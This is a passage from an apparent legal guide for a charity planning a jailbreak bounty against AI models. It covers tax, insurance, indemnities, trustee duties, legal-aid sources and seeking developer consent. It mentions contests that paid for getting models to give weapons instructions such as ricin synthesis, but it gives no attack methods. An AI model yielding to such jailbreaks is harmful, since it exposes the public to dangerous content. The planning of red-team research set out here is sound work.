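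Other countries have their own rules on prizes. OpenAI excluded Argentina, Brazil and places under sanctions from a model-building contest. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* for one prize make winners responsible for checking that they may legally accept the money. Such a clause saves an organiser work, but it wouldn't protect the charity if paying the prize broke the law.

A tax adviser should say whether each prize is taxable, which forms the charity must file, and whether it must withhold tax from foreign winners. The usual US rate is 30%, but it depends on where the income legally arises and on tax treaties. If the charity is a private foundation, the adviser should also check whether the IRS must approve its selection process in advance. The bounty's rules should state whether the advertised prize is before or after tax.

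**Insurance.** The charity should have a broker and a lawyer check whether its policy covers claims over what participants do, lawsuits in other countries, and legal costs as well as damages. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts, which a developer will certainly allege. Many policies require the customer to report a threatened claim promptly, so the charity should find out whether a cease-and-desist letter counts. It must describe the contest honestly when it applies, because an insurer that thought it was covering an essay competition may refuse to pay claims over a jailbreak bounty.

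**Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The charity could demand one from participants, but a student couldn't pay a $500,000 claim and might be scared away by the demand. If the charity instead promised to pay up to $5,000 of each participant's legal costs, it could owe 200 participants $1 million, ten times the prize fund. It could afford the promise with a total cap of, say, $50,000, but it would have to set out in the rules how participants would share the money. The lawyer should also look for indemnities the charity gives unintentionally, for example by accepting a developer's business terms or the Llama licence.

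**Trustees.** The people who govern an American charity must take reasonable care and spend its money on its charitable purposes. They should ask whether the bounty fits those purposes, whether any donor restricted how the charity may use the money, and whether a trustee who works for a rival developer should take no part in the decision. Trustees who take advice and record their reasons are usually safe from personal claims, but less so if they personally direct unlawful conduct. Power's chief executive was held personally liable for doing that. Knowingly paying for crimes could also endanger the charity's tax-exempt status.

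### Where an organiser can find legal help

EFF's Coders' Rights Project is the best-known source of help for security researchers in the United States. It defends some of them in court and advises others before they get into trouble. EFF writes that it often discusses CFAA risk with clients who only build tools for others. The charity is in a similar position to these clients because it also enables other people's access.

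EFF looks for cases that would shape the law, help many people, and involve someone who can't afford a lawyer. A lawsuit over whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access would do well on the first two criteria. But a charity with $100,000 for prizes may seem able to pay for its own defence, and EFF prefers to file a supporting brief in such cases. It also generally avoids tax questions, so it couldn't handle all of the charity's legal issues. EFF's intake coordinator handles thousands of requests a year, and EFF can take only a small percentage of them, though it offers referrals for some of the others.

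The Security Research Legal Defense Fund pays for lawyers instead of supplying them. Casey Ellis (2026), in *Joining the Security Research Legal Defense Fund Board*, explains that applicants must be facing legal threats over good-faith vulnerability research and show financial need. The fund therefore cannot pay for advice before launch, and an organiser that only paid prizes would struggle to describe itself as a researcher. A participant threatened by a developer would be a better applicant, as long as the board, which votes on each grant, accepted that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. The fund is also small. *Security Research Legal Defense Fund In*, an entry in an online charity database, lists its 2024 assets as about $323,000, which one long lawsuit could use up.

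University clinics look more promising for advice before launch. Supervised law students do the work, and the client pays nothing. New York University's Technology Law and Policy Clinic represents nonprofits as well as individuals, according to Park and Albert, so it takes clients like this charity. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic also gives security researchers free help and may find them another lawyer if it can't help them itself. Clinics have limited places and follow the academic year, so the charity should apply months ahead. New Media Rights, which handles internet and copyright matters, also accepts requests from organisations and works for free or at a reduced fee.

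The AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund would not have helped. Its civictech.guide entry describes grants for whistleblowers, and the directory listed the fund as inactive in April 2026.

These organisations are all American. A participant questioned by police in Lisbon or London needs a local criminal lawyer. EFF may be able to suggest one.

### Paying for advice or asking the developer first

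Asking a developer for permission takes almost no effort, and consent would remove most of the contract and access claims. Developers sometimes agree to contests. OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The training company Learn Prompting ran a jailbreak contest that it billed as a joint event with OpenAI. One part offered $50,000 in prizes for getting a model to explain how to make weapons such as ricin.

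The charity should still expect many developers to refuse or not reply. Most developers' public promises still leave out jailbreaks, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. A refusal would also be evidence that the charity knew it had no permission, but for a jailbreak bounty the published terms already show nearly the same thing.

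Asking for consent is riskier if someone at the charity has already tested the model. EFF describes a researcher who has broken the law by accident and can't report a flaw without revealing what they did. The charity can avoid this problem by asking before anyone runs a pilot. If someone has already run one, the charity should see a lawyer before asking.

It makes sense to pay for a little legal advice, then ask the developer for consent, and pay for more advice only if the developer refuses. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 an hour. Six hours to review the rules and draft the request would cost $3,000, or 3% of the prize fund. The request should name the models, the dates and the number of participants, and ask the developer to cover the organiser and judges as well as the testers. It should also say that the charity will not treat silence as consent.

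If the developer says yes, the charity can spend the rest of its legal budget on what consent doesn't cover, such as illegal images, prize rules and other companies' services. If the developer says no, the charity can move the contest to a model licensed under Apache 2.0, which would require far less legal advice. It would need the full set of specialists only if it went ahead on the closed model without consent, and in that case it should budget for their fees before announcing the prize.
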